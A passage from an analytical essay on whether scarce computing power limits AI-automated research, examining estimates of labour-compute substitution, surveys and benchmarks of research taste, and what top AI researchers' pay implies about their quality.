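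Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies that minimise costs use σ% more computing power per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more labour can make up for a lack of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and scarce chips eventually stop extra labour from helping.

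For example, suppose chips and labour have equal weight, and labour increases 100-fold while the chips stay the same. At σ = 2.58, research effort grows about 35-fold. At σ = 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and no amount of extra labour would make it double. At σ = 0, extra labour adds nothing.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 company-years. They compared changes in computing power per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computing power, and did this in two ways:

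- When they counted all research compute alike, σ came out at 2.58, so chips and labour looked like strong substitutes.
- When they counted experiments near the frontier scale, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make chips and labour perfect complements.

The estimates differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies that bought far more computing power per employee may have been replacing labour with cheap chips. They may also have needed the extra computing power because useful experiments had become so large.

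Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They describe their checks on the first estimate as giving similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range where labour and compute are complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

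Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as equally good. So even with a reliable estimate of σ, we would know whether more researchers can replace chips, but not whether better ones can.

### Does scarcity make taste more valuable or limit it?

Whitfill and Wu's model could account for taste through x, a number they use in counting frontier experiments to represent how well researchers can extrapolate from small trials. If a trial at a thousandth of the frontier scale is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000, and the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. They keep x fixed, but a researcher with excellent taste may be able to learn from smaller trials than a median one needs, which would raise x. Better researchers would then have the same effect as additional chips, even where additional researchers add nothing. If chips and labour are strong complements, the gap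 between median and top researchers may therefore matter more than it would otherwise.

Suppose a company has 100 ideas, of which 20 are good, and can't tell which without testing them. If it has enough chips to test all 100, it finds all 20, and taste in choosing experiments makes no difference. If it can test only 50, it finds 10 good ideas on average by choosing at random and all 20 by choosing perfectly, so perfect taste doubles the result. If it can test only 10, it finds 2 on average by choosing at random and 10 by choosing perfectly, which is five times as many.

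So scarcity makes taste more valuable, up to a point. If the company can run only 5 tests, a researcher who chooses perfectly still finds five times as many good ideas as one who chooses at random, but that is only 5 ideas. To do better than that, a researcher would have to think of better ideas or learn more from each result.

People who think computing power sets the pace of AI progress can accept all this and still expect small gains from AI researchers. If top human teams already choose experiments well, AI researchers may have little room to improve on them. Taste may also vary less between researchers than their salaries suggest. Improving researchers would then bring steeply diminishing returns, much as adding more of them does. In reply to a similar argument, Greenblatt and Lifland say that nobody knows how close today's researchers are to the limit. That is fair, but it also means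 nobody can rule out a low limit.

The answer may depend on the kind of problem. Cunningham's draft *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) compares research to searching a landscape whose shape is hidden. If every point is independent of the others, as in a search for new species, intelligence hardly helps and progress depends on how many points people can test. If nearby points resemble each other, a simple rule for extrapolating from neighbours is enough. If the landscape has a deep structure, as in protein folding, a better mind can use results from one place to predict results far away, and AI could speed up progress a great deal.

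Small experiments in AI research seem to predict results at large scale only some of the time. Techniques such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, have stayed useful as models grew enormously, but many ideas that worked in small models failed in large ones. Good research taste may well matter a lot where small tests are informative, and much less where only a huge training run gives the answer. But small tests also let large numbers of agents try everything, which reduces the advantage of better researchers over more numerous ones.

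Scarce chips may also slow the growth of taste. *You can't skip exploration* describes how people use taste to choose informative observations, which then improve their taste. If AI researchers learn taste mainly from experiments, a shortage of experiments limits how quickly they improve, however fast they think. A million copies of an AI researcher could all learn from every experiment the company runs, which no human researcher can do, but that supply of experiments would still be limited.

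### What happens when every researcher is the same?

Copying the best researcher gives a company more researchers of the highest quality but less variety among them. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of an AI model share its biases, so they tend to miss the same things. Trammell considers this a severe limitation of current systems. He says they are much less diverse than human teams of the same size, but he doesn't offer a measurement.

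A million copies of the superstar would all learn from the same three of the ten experiments, while two very good researchers who notice entirely different things would learn from four between them. A company could therefore replace a varied human team with copies of its best member, raise the average quality of its staff, and learn less from its computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that, for this reason, AI researchers could match any individual human and still do worse than a human group. They assume AutomatedCorp has solved the problem, so their 20-fold estimate doesn't include any loss from it.

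Trammell expects companies to eventually overcome the lack of variety among copies of an AI model. They can alter an artificial network far more easily than a human brain, so further training on different data or work experience could produce AI teams more varied than any human one. But each variant would need to be good at research. Until companies can produce such variants, they might learn more by running several different models than by running more copies of the best one.

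## How much better are the best AI researchers than typical ones?

The most direct estimate of the gap between median and top researchers at frontier AI companies comes from eight people's guesses. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times as fast.

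When respondents considered only research taste, not engineering, the median fell to 3.25. If taste and everything else multiply together, the best researchers' advantage in everything else is only about 1.9 times. Medians from two survey questions don't have to multiply exactly, but respondents apparently saw taste as the larger part of the gap.

With only eight answers, the median falls halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so a single changed answer could move it noticeably. The respondents were also friends of two forecasters who expect AI research to speed up a great deal, and they may share some of their views. Nobody has worked at a company made up entirely of its best people, so even someone who knew every colleague's ability would have had to imagine the result. These problems make the figure unreliable, but we can't tell from them whether it is too high or too low. Kokotajlo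 and Lifland also base their belief in a large gap on conversations with researchers and on differences in pay.

### What would a sixfold gap mean?

The survey question compares two imaginary companies, so the answer only indirectly compares individual researchers. A company of top researchers would still lose time to coordination, duplicated work and waiting for chips. If these losses are large, the best researcher must be far more than 6.25 times as valuable as the median one for the company to go 6.25 times as fast.

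For example, suppose that having better people works like having more people, and that a company's speed rises with its labour to the power of 0.4. The company then needs about 98 times the labour to go 6.25 times as fast, so each star would have to do the work of about 98 median colleagues. If we count only the stars' better research taste, the figure is 19. But if a star gets 6.25 times as much out of every experiment, the star is 6.25 times as good as the median researcher.

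So two people might agree about how fast the two companies would progress, even if one says the best researchers are six times as good and the other says a hundred times. This makes it risky to compare a survey answer with a hundredfold difference in pay as if both used the same units.

Real companies also already employ their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that replacing today's mix of staff with people at the top level would capture half of the gap. They halve the gap in multiplicative terms by taking the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 5. The half is a guess, and the true share depends on how many of a company's important experiments its best researchers already choose.

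### How quickly do the best pull away from the merely excellent?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario that *Takeoff Forecast* accompanied, later surveyed 12 people about research taste. Their answers allow a comparison between two stretches of the distribution, from the median researcher to the best and from the 90th percentile to the best. Taste rose at about the same rate per standard deviation on both. The median ratio between the two rates was 1.01 on the assumption that the best researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 on the assumption that he or she is the best of 100. (The assumption matters because the best of a larger group is usually more standard deviations above the median.)

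A ratio near 1 fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve and each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. A ratio well above 1 would have meant that the very best researchers are further ahead of other excellent ones than a lognormal distribution predicts. But twelve people's impressions are weak evidence about the top of the distribution, because most of them will have met very few researchers at that level.

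The group's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, uses a lognormal distribution in which researchers at the 99.9th percentile have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

The table shows what a lognormal distribution implies for this gap and three others, assuming total output is the sum of everyone's contributions. If all researchers were equally good, the best 1% would produce 1% of the total and the best 10% would produce 10%.

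| Median to 99.9th percentile | Gain per standard deviation | Median to 90th percentile | Share of total from the best 1% | Share of total from the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7x | 1.5x | 1.7x | 3% | 20% |
| 6.25x | 1.8x | 2.1x | 4% | 25% |
| 26x | 2.9x | 3.8x | 10% | 41% |
| 100x | 4.4x | 6.8x | 20% | 58% |

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research taste appears to be heavy-tailed, but their survey doesn't support this very well if it means that a few people account for a large share of the total. With a sixfold gap, the best 1% of researchers contribute 4% of the total, and a company that lost them could replace their output by hiring about 4% more people of average quality. A few people would account for a large share only if the gap were several times larger than the respondents thought.

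But adding up contributions may understate how much the best researchers matter. If one researcher decides what fifty others work on, a mistake wastes fifty people's time. That researcher could have only modestly better taste than the median researcher and still have a much larger effect on the company.

### Better than whom?

Frontier companies hire selectively, so the gap among their staff is narrower than the gap across the whole field. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a frontier company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. Multiplying by the survey's 3.25 would give the best frontier researchers about 10 to 33 times the taste of the global median researcher.

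A simple calculation suggests that the lower end of that range is consistent with the survey. Suppose taste is lognormal across the whole field and a company hires about a hundred researchers at random from the top tenth. Its median employee is then at the field's 95th percentile, and its best is near the 99.9th. For the best employee to have 3.25 times the median employee's taste, the median employee must have about 3.8 times the taste of the field's median researcher, and the best about 12 times. Companies can't identify the top tenth perfectly, though, and less accurate hiring would leave more of the field's variation inside the company.

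Kokotajlo and Lifland note that, judging by salaries, the worst researcher at a company seems much closer to the median than the best one does. They attribute this to the hiring bar, which keeps out most weak researchers but doesn't limit how good anyone can be. They ignore this asymmetry in their forecast for lack of time.

### Many small advantages

In 1957, the physicist William Shockley proposed that some scientists produce far more than others because producing a result takes several separate abilities, and output depends on the product of these abilities rather than their sum. With eight such abilities, someone who is 50% better at each would produce 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much, without having to be extraordinary at any one of them.

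The same reasoning leads to the lognormal distribution in the table. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve.

The size of the gap in Shockley's model depends mostly on how unusual it is to be 50% better at one skill. If that is one standard deviation, and the eight skills are independent, the best researcher in a thousand produces about 35 times as much as the median. If it is two standard deviations, and the skills are still independent, the ratio is only about 6, which is close to the survey's answer. The gap is wider in both cases if people who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others. The model therefore shows that wide gaps can arise easily, but estimating the actual gap would require data on the separate skills.

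The skills multiply less when researchers work in teams. A lone scientist who writes badly may never publish, but a researcher at an AI company can have an engineer write the code and someone else run the experiments. AI agents now do much of this work for everyone. If good agents made people equally productive at four of the eight skills, a researcher who was 50% better than a typical one at each of the other four would produce about 5 times as much, compared with 26 times for someone 50% better at all eight without that help.

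Epoch AI, by contrast, expects the best people, those with deep research intuitions and management experience, to see growing boosts to their productivity as research becomes more a matter of managing large numbers of AI agents. Both effects seem plausible, since agents could make differences in engineering skill irrelevant while amplifying the effects of differences in research taste.

### Ability, luck and access to chips

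A record of great results can also exaggerate a researcher's ability. Suppose ability and luck contribute equally to the variation in output, measured on a logarithmic scale. A researcher with ten times the median output then has, on average, only about 3.2 times the median ability. The rest is luck, which a company would not reproduce by copying the researcher's skill.

Early luck can also compound. Two researchers might each have a 10% chance of finding something useful in any experiment. If the company gives one of them eight of every ten later experiments because she succeeds first, she will make about eight discoveries in the next 100 experiments and her colleague will make about two, even though they are equally good at research.

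Separating these influences requires giving several researchers the same problem and the same resources. METR has done this on a large scale with short software and research tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), skilled professionals averaging about five years of relevant experience attempted tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench (a set of AI research problems). They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, compared with 236 successes in 249 attempts at a set of shorter tasks.

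These success rates show that competent people often fail at moderately long technical work, but they don't show how much the best outperform the median, because they depend on the threshold the task designers chose for success. Completion times give a ratio, but people who never finish have no completion time, so comparing times leaves out some of the largest differences. Epoch AI considers RE-Bench a valiant effort to measure quality but objects that its tasks, such as fine-tuning GPT-2, are small and isolated. Frontier research involves millions of lines of code, vague goals and coordination between many people.

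### Measuring taste directly

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best attempt so far to measure taste separately from coding. It consists of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, which are kept private so that no AI system could have seen the answers. The person or AI system being tested only decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs everyone's experiments on a single H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time.

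Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as efficiency in using this compute. If one researcher needs 20 hours to reach a score that another reaches in 40, the faster one has twice the taste. This fits the question about scarce chips well, since doubling taste then has the same effect as having hardware that runs each experiment twice as fast. (It doesn't have the same effect as having twice as many chips, because a larger number of chips allows more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning.)

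Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance, but not how far the best expert outperformed a typical one, because they built the benchmark to compare AI systems with people. They use the best human attempt at each task as their baseline.

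Even with those scores, about three experts per task would be too few to estimate the gap between the median and the top. Each expert also made only one attempt, so we can't tell how much of the variance reflects ability. Someone who happened to try the right idea first would seem to have excellent taste. Equal budgets at least remove the advantage successful researchers get from having more chips.

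The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 times the experts' compute efficiency, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline is the best of about three people, so a typical expert would presumably do worse. If the AI Futures Model is right about the spread of taste, and luck plays no part, the best of three would have about 1.4 times the taste of a median expert. Opus 5.5 would then have about 3.3 times the median expert's taste on these tasks, not far below the 3.7 that the AI Futures Model assigns to the best human in a thousand. This calculation is rough and depends heavily on the spread among people, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

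The result is compatible with the OpenAI researchers' view that agents lack taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn give every participant a problem and a reliable way to score solutions, and don't test the ability to choose a problem worth solving. The benchmark is also weak evidence about the ability to invent new methods. When an AI system classified the human experts' final submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published components, 8% changed a component's structure, and none introduced a new component. If top researchers stand out mainly because they occasionally invent something like the transformer, a 40-hour test with one chip is unlikely to reveal their advantage.

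### The same gap looks different in results

The benchmark also shows how much the size of a gap depends on what people measure. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, but its final scores were only 1.14 times as good. GPT-5.2 had 0.28 times the baseline's efficiency, so the human experts needed much less compute to reach the same score, yet it still achieved 70% of their final result. (These scores count a deliberately weak solution as 0 and the best human solution as 1.)

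The two measures differ because progress on a task gets harder. A researcher with better taste finds the early improvements sooner, then spends the remaining hours on small ones while a weaker researcher slowly catches up. The difference between researchers can therefore look tiny when judged by their final models but enormous when judged by their chip bills.

Efficiency is probably the more useful measure for an intelligence explosion, since the argument is about how soon each improvement arrives. But it can make a small difference in the quality of a company's models look like a large difference in the quality of its researchers. It can also rank researchers differently than final scores do. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its estimated efficiency was slightly lower than Opus 5.5's but its final scores were better (1.29 times the baseline's),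 although both differences are too uncertain to be sure of.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked at what set the strongest human attempts apart. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied when nothing important changed, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that. This simple habit can save a lot of compute. If a researcher tests 20 useless changes once each against a single baseline run, about 10 will look like improvements by chance. Requiring a gain larger than one standard deviation of the noise reduces that to about 5, so fewer later experiments build on false improvements.

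Real research rarely comes with a reliable score, and the gap between good and mediocre judgement might be wider without one. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on two AI models by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Performance relative to the human baseline fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. The better model's advantage grew from 8-fold to about 9.5-fold, a small change given the uncertainty. The result doesn't clearly show that vaguer goals widen the gap, but the humans never attempted the harder version, and people may differ from each other in ways that two models from the same company don't.

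### Do experts agree on what good taste is?

Another way to study taste is to have several researchers judge the same research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by an AI system. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After it, agreement was 68% among judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, and 77% when Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores.

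The low initial agreement could mean that nobody's taste is very good, or that one researcher's taste is far better than everyone else's. If all the researchers are equally good and make independent errors, 53% agreement implies that each picks the better proposal about 62% of the time. But if one researcher is always right and the others are right 53% of the time, the others will also agree with that researcher 53% of the time.

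The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Some of the disagreement also had mundane causes, such as a researcher misreading a proposal, and some pairs of proposals may have been about equally good. To find out whose judgement was better, someone would have to carry out the proposed research and see what it achieved.

This is also a problem for the surveys, because respondents had to judge the best person at their company mostly from that person's decisions and results. If experienced researchers can barely agree on which of two written plans is better, they may not judge their colleagues' taste accurately either. They have years of results to go on, but those results also depend on luck and access to chips.

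### A plausible range

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% interval for their half of the gap is 1.25 to 5. Applying the same assumption to the whole gap gives about 1.6 to 25. That range is probably a fair summary of current knowledge of the gap in research speed between the median and top researchers at a frontier company. The surveys' central estimates are about 3 to 6. Shockley's model is compatible with those figures and with much larger ones, and measurements of expert performance don't yet rule out any value in the range.

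This evidence doesn't directly show that the best researchers at a company work a hundred times as fast as the median researcher there. More plausibly, one of the best frontier researchers might be a hundred times as good as a weak researcher elsewhere, or worth a hundred median colleagues at a company where extra staff add little.

Better evidence would not be very expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of $9,123 on each human attempt, including the expert's time. At that rate, having ten researchers each attempt all eight tasks would cost about $730,000, or roughly nine days' pay for someone who earns $30 million a year. Each researcher would need about thirteen working weeks, and some of the tasks would fall outside their specialities. But the results would show whether the same people kept doing well on different problems, which is the most obvious way to tell ability from luck.

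## Does a hundredfold pay gap show a hundredfold quality gap?

Pay is much better evidence that researcher quality matters than it is of how wide the quality gap is. AI companies see far more of their researchers' work than any outsider does, and they act on their judgement of it when they set pay. But a thirtyfold difference in pay doesn't show that one researcher is about thirty times as good as another. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly base their belief in a large quality gap on differences in pay. They also cite the very high packages that companies pay top researchers in response to people who see computing power as the dominant driver of AI progress.

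### What AI researchers earn

Epoch AI puts researchers' pay at about $50,000 to over $30 million, a 600-fold gap. It took postdocs' pay from a government report, ordinary OpenAI researchers' pay from a salary website, and star researchers' pay from news stories, so the top figure is the least reliable.

Ordinary pay at frontier companies has risen quickly. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent £87 million on their salaries and £168 million on shares for them, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. With pensions and benefits, that is about £2.3 million (roughly $3 million) per employee, 109% more than in 2024. The average includes sales and policy staff, who presumably earn less than the researchers, so a $30 million package is probably at most about ten times what a typical researcher there earns.

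The top figures are less certain. Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's AI model team, more than $200 million over several years, according to 이, in *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed this, and a researcher who moved there said he had received no such bonus. The size of the pay gap depends heavily on whether $100 million is a bonus, a year's pay or the total value of a four-year contract.

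Chinese companies show a similar spread. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes these tiers:

| Group | Annual package | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the model teams | Over 100 million yuan | A few per company |
| Well-known specialists | Over 10 million yuan | 10 to 20 per large company |
| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan or more | Dozens per company |
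| Front-line researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan | The largest group |

On these figures, the top people earn about 40 times as much as front-line researchers. But ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts packages for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million), which would lower the ratio to about 8.

Pay also changes much faster than ability. Wallstreetcn reports that the minimum pay an ordinary researcher would accept doubled in a year, from about 1 million yuan to 2 million, and that one researcher's pay tripled when they changed companies. By November 2026 the market had partly reversed. In ifeng's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026), Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruitment at ByteDance and Meituan, said that there were now too many people in the top hundred for the jobs available in foundation models. He thought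 that people who can open up new directions were still scarce.

### How small differences in ability become large differences in pay

The economist Sherwin Rosen described the superstar effect in 1981. According to Epoch AI, it requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that a larger quantity of ordinary work is a poor substitute for better work.

Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and got far more attention than the runner-up. Two slightly slower runners together could not have matched him. Plumbers also differ in skill, but even the best can only do one job at a time. In American wage data, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

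AI research seems to satisfy the first condition, because an improvement to a model reaches all of its users at once. If a model brings in $50 billion a year and a slightly better researcher would raise that by 0.1%, the researcher's edge is worth $50 million a year in revenue. The $50 billion is close to Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, so at that margin the edge would be worth about $33 million a year.

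The same edge would have been worth much less a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so 0.1% of it grew from about $1.2 million to $16 million. A researcher could have become 14 times as valuable to the company without getting any better at research.

The researcher receives this money only if another company would gain a similar amount by hiring them. If Anthropic were the only possible employer, it could offer a little more than the researcher would earn outside AI and keep the rest.

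As for the second condition, companies that pay one person $30 million apparently don't expect thirty colleagues at $1 million each to do the same job. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in 2025 that research on superintelligence needs the smallest group that can keep the whole system in mind, whereas hundreds or thousands of people can divide up improvements to Instagram. In his lecture slides on superstars, Autor (2026) calls this indivisibility, because an employer can't combine many workers into one "super-worker". He notes that earnings may then be far more skewed than workers' abilities.

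### What chief executives' pay implies about their talent

Competition between companies can widen pay gaps further. Suppose three companies are worth $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion, and each needs one manager. The best manager would raise any company's value by 0.01% more than the second-best, who would raise it by 0.01% more than the third-best. The third-best manager works for the smallest company and earns $1 million.

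The smallest company would gain $10 million by hiring the second manager instead, so the middle company has to pay at least $11 million to keep that manager. The middle company would gain $20 million from the best manager, so the largest company has to pay at least $31 million. The best manager earns 31 times as much as the third but makes only a 0.02% difference to a company's value.

*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) applied this reasoning to the 500 largest American companies. It assumed that the most talented chief executives run the largest companies, and inferred differences in talent from pay and company size. In 2004, median pay in the group was $8.34 million, and the 250th-largest company was worth about $25 billion. Having the best chief executive for a year, at no extra cost, would have raised that company's value by only 0.016%, or about $4 million.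 Yet in the same model, the best chief executive earns 530% more than the 250th.

Part of the argument doesn't depend on the model's details. If a $25 billion company declines to hire a better chief executive who costs $25 million more, it must expect them to add less than 0.1% to its value. Likewise, a company that pays an extra $25 million for a researcher expects at least that much benefit, and one that drops out of the bidding at that price expects less. These limits are in dollars, though, and don't directly measure how much faster research would go.

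The evidence for this account of executive pay is mixed. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that pay kept following company value after the original study. When average company value fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009, pay fell by 28%, and when value rose by 19% over the next two years, pay rose by 22%. However, Gabaix and Landier admit their basic model doesn't fit the United States before 1970 or Japan. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* links the market for talent to some pay practices but finds no evidence that it explains the overall rise in pay. Others think executives extract more pay than they are worth. Talent may also vary more than pay implies, since companies can only pay for the talent they can recognise.

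In the model, if 10% of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of the same size, everyone's pay roughly doubles because the other companies have to compete. If 10% decide to pay half as much, everyone's pay falls by only 9%. This seems especially relevant to Meta's offers, because it means a few very generous employers could raise pay at the top of AI research without any change in the researchers.

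The comparison with chief executives is imperfect, since an AI company has one chief executive and hundreds of researchers. Someone who makes a company 0.016% more valuable might still be a much better researcher than a colleague, if each researcher contributes only a small part of the total. But in both cases, pay reflects the stakes as well as the talent.

### Races, secrets and rivals

Competition between companies makes small advantages even more valuable. Epoch AI suggests that companies may be competing for a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the prize is worth $10 trillion, an extra one-in-a-million chance of winning it is worth $10 million. Epoch AI compares these companies to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster than each other with almost no benefit to society.

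People who think AI development is mainly limited by computing power can explain the salaries in a similar way. On this view, research taste varies fairly smoothly between people and extra researchers add little, but even a small lead greatly increases a company's payoff. Customers pay a premium for a model that nobody else can match, and the premium disappears when competitors catch up.

Suppose a company earns an extra $70 million for each day that its model has no equal. A researcher who makes a 180-day project 1% faster brings the release forward by 1.8 days, which is worth about $126 million. If the company is a month behind its rival, finishing 1.8 days sooner earns none of this premium. The quality of the research is the same in both cases, but its value depends on whether the company is ahead.

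The rapid fall in the price of using AI models fits this explanation, as does the effort companies put into products that keep customers loyal. But prices would also fall if software became more efficient, so this evidence provides only modest support.

Companies also pay for what researchers know. Wallstreetcn describes the competition for talent as a way to buy "recipes", meaning details such as the mix of training data and the settings that other companies have found by trial and error. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so someone who already knows that an experiment fails can save a company several researchers' salaries. A headhunter quoted in the article thinks only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training. 이 cites a recruiter's estimate that 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can build and release a foundation model.

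This part of a salary is weak evidence of what an AI system would gain by matching the best researcher. A company that automates its own research can give the results of its experiments to a mediocre AI system as easily as to an excellent one. It can't give competitors' secrets to any system, however good the system's taste is.

A company may also pay to keep a researcher away from a rival. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies base their offers on what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. If a researcher would add $10 million to a company's profits, but would cost it another $20 million by working for a rival, the company should be willing to pay up to $30 million. Two-thirds of that pay would be for keeping the researcher from the rival, not for their work at the company. 宁 expects the premium to move elsewhere when the bottleneck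 does, even if the person stays in the same job.

Researchers can also be valuable because they manage others well. Someone who makes fifty colleagues 10% more productive is worth five extra colleagues, even if that person's own experiments are no better than anyone else's. This is researcher quality in the sense that it produces more progress, but copying the manager fifty times wouldn't produce fifty times the benefit unless each copy also had a team to manage.

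### Companies spend more on chips than on people

High salaries are weaker evidence against the importance of computing power than Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest, because expensive computing power is one reason for the salaries. Wei argued that 100 million yuan a year isn't expensive for a top researcher when a company spends tens of billions on training. On a budget of 30 billion yuan, the researcher would cover that salary by preventing 0.33% of the budget from being wasted. If chips were cheap and plentiful, wasting them would matter less, and companies would have less reason to pay so much for someone who can prevent it.

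Company budgets also seem to support the view that chips matter most. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and internal use. In the same period it recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay for its entire staff, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

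That comparison leaves out cash salaries and greatly understates stock pay. Anthropic doesn't count most of its stock awards as an expense until it lists its shares on the stock market, and it has $26.8 billion still to record, mostly over about two years. That is very roughly $14 billion a year, similar to the roughly $12 billion a year it was spending on computing for research. But not all the stock goes to researchers, and Anthropic's spending on chips is about to grow enormously. Its five largest computing contracts would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver the capacity, although much of that capacity will serve customers. So Anthropic spends more on chips than on researchers, but the gap is smaller than it appears from its accounts for early 2026.

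Better researchers can be worth a lot even to a company with a large budget for chips. A company that spends sensibly should shift money between chips and people until another dollar on either brings the same benefit. In a standard economic model (the Cobb-Douglas production function), each input's share of spending then equals its exponent. If people account for 27% of the research budget, as the recorded Anthropic figures would suggest, doubling research labour makes progress 21% faster, or 41% faster if they account for half.

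Like Whitfill and Wu's model, this one doesn't distinguish between having better researchers and having more of them. It also assumes that chips and labour can partly replace each other at any scale, which sceptics doubt.

### What pay can establish

People who believe the quality gap is large have a good reply based on the superstar effect. If high pay depends on ordinary researchers being poor substitutes for better ones, then high pay is evidence that quality matters.

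However, Perri (2014) points out in *Substitution and superstars* that Rosen's formal model doesn't require poor substitution, since talented people can earn disproportionately more simply by producing more. But a company that could replace a star with ten ordinary researchers at $1 million each would have no reason to pay the star $30 million for research. Either the star produces as much as thirty of them, or no number of them can do what the star does. In both cases quality matters at the margin, assuming the company is paying for research and has judged the researcher correctly.

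So pay is some evidence that researcher quality matters even when chips are scarce, but it isn't evidence against the view that chips set the overall pace and researchers can only improve on it a little.

Converting pay into a quality gap requires knowing how much research progress is worth to the company. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and has 1,000 typical researchers, each of whom earns $1 million and contributes 0.1% of its research progress. It hires a star for $30 million and just breaks even on the extra $29 million, which is 0.058% of its revenue. If contributions simply add up, and we ignore other costs, the star's quality depends on how strongly revenue responds to faster research:

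| Extra revenue from 1% faster research | Extra progress from the star | Star's quality, relative to a typical researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2.9% | 30x |
| 0.1% | 0.58% | 6.8x |
| 1% | 0.058% | 1.6x |
| 3% | 0.019% | 1.2x |

The quality gap equals the pay gap only in the first row, where a typical researcher brings in and earns $1 million. In the third row, the star earns thirty times as much as a typical researcher but is 1.6 times as good. The typical researcher in that row brings in $50 million and still earns $1 million, perhaps because many other people could do the job.

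These figures would be too low if the company pays the star less than the star is worth to it, and too high if some of the money pays for secrets or keeps the star away from a rival. We don't know the size of these effects or which row of the table is right, so we can't use salaries to work out whether the best researchers are closer to 1.2 or 30 times as good as typical ones. The survey estimates of about three to six times are flimsy, but the pay data give no good reason to raise them.

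## Do AI companies judge researcher quality correctly?

The calculations based on pay assume that a company knows how good its star researcher is. The company could misjudge the gap between its best and median researchers, or it could be wrong about which researchers are the best. Both are errors of calibration, which is how well companies' beliefs about researcher quality match the truth, but they have quite different effects.

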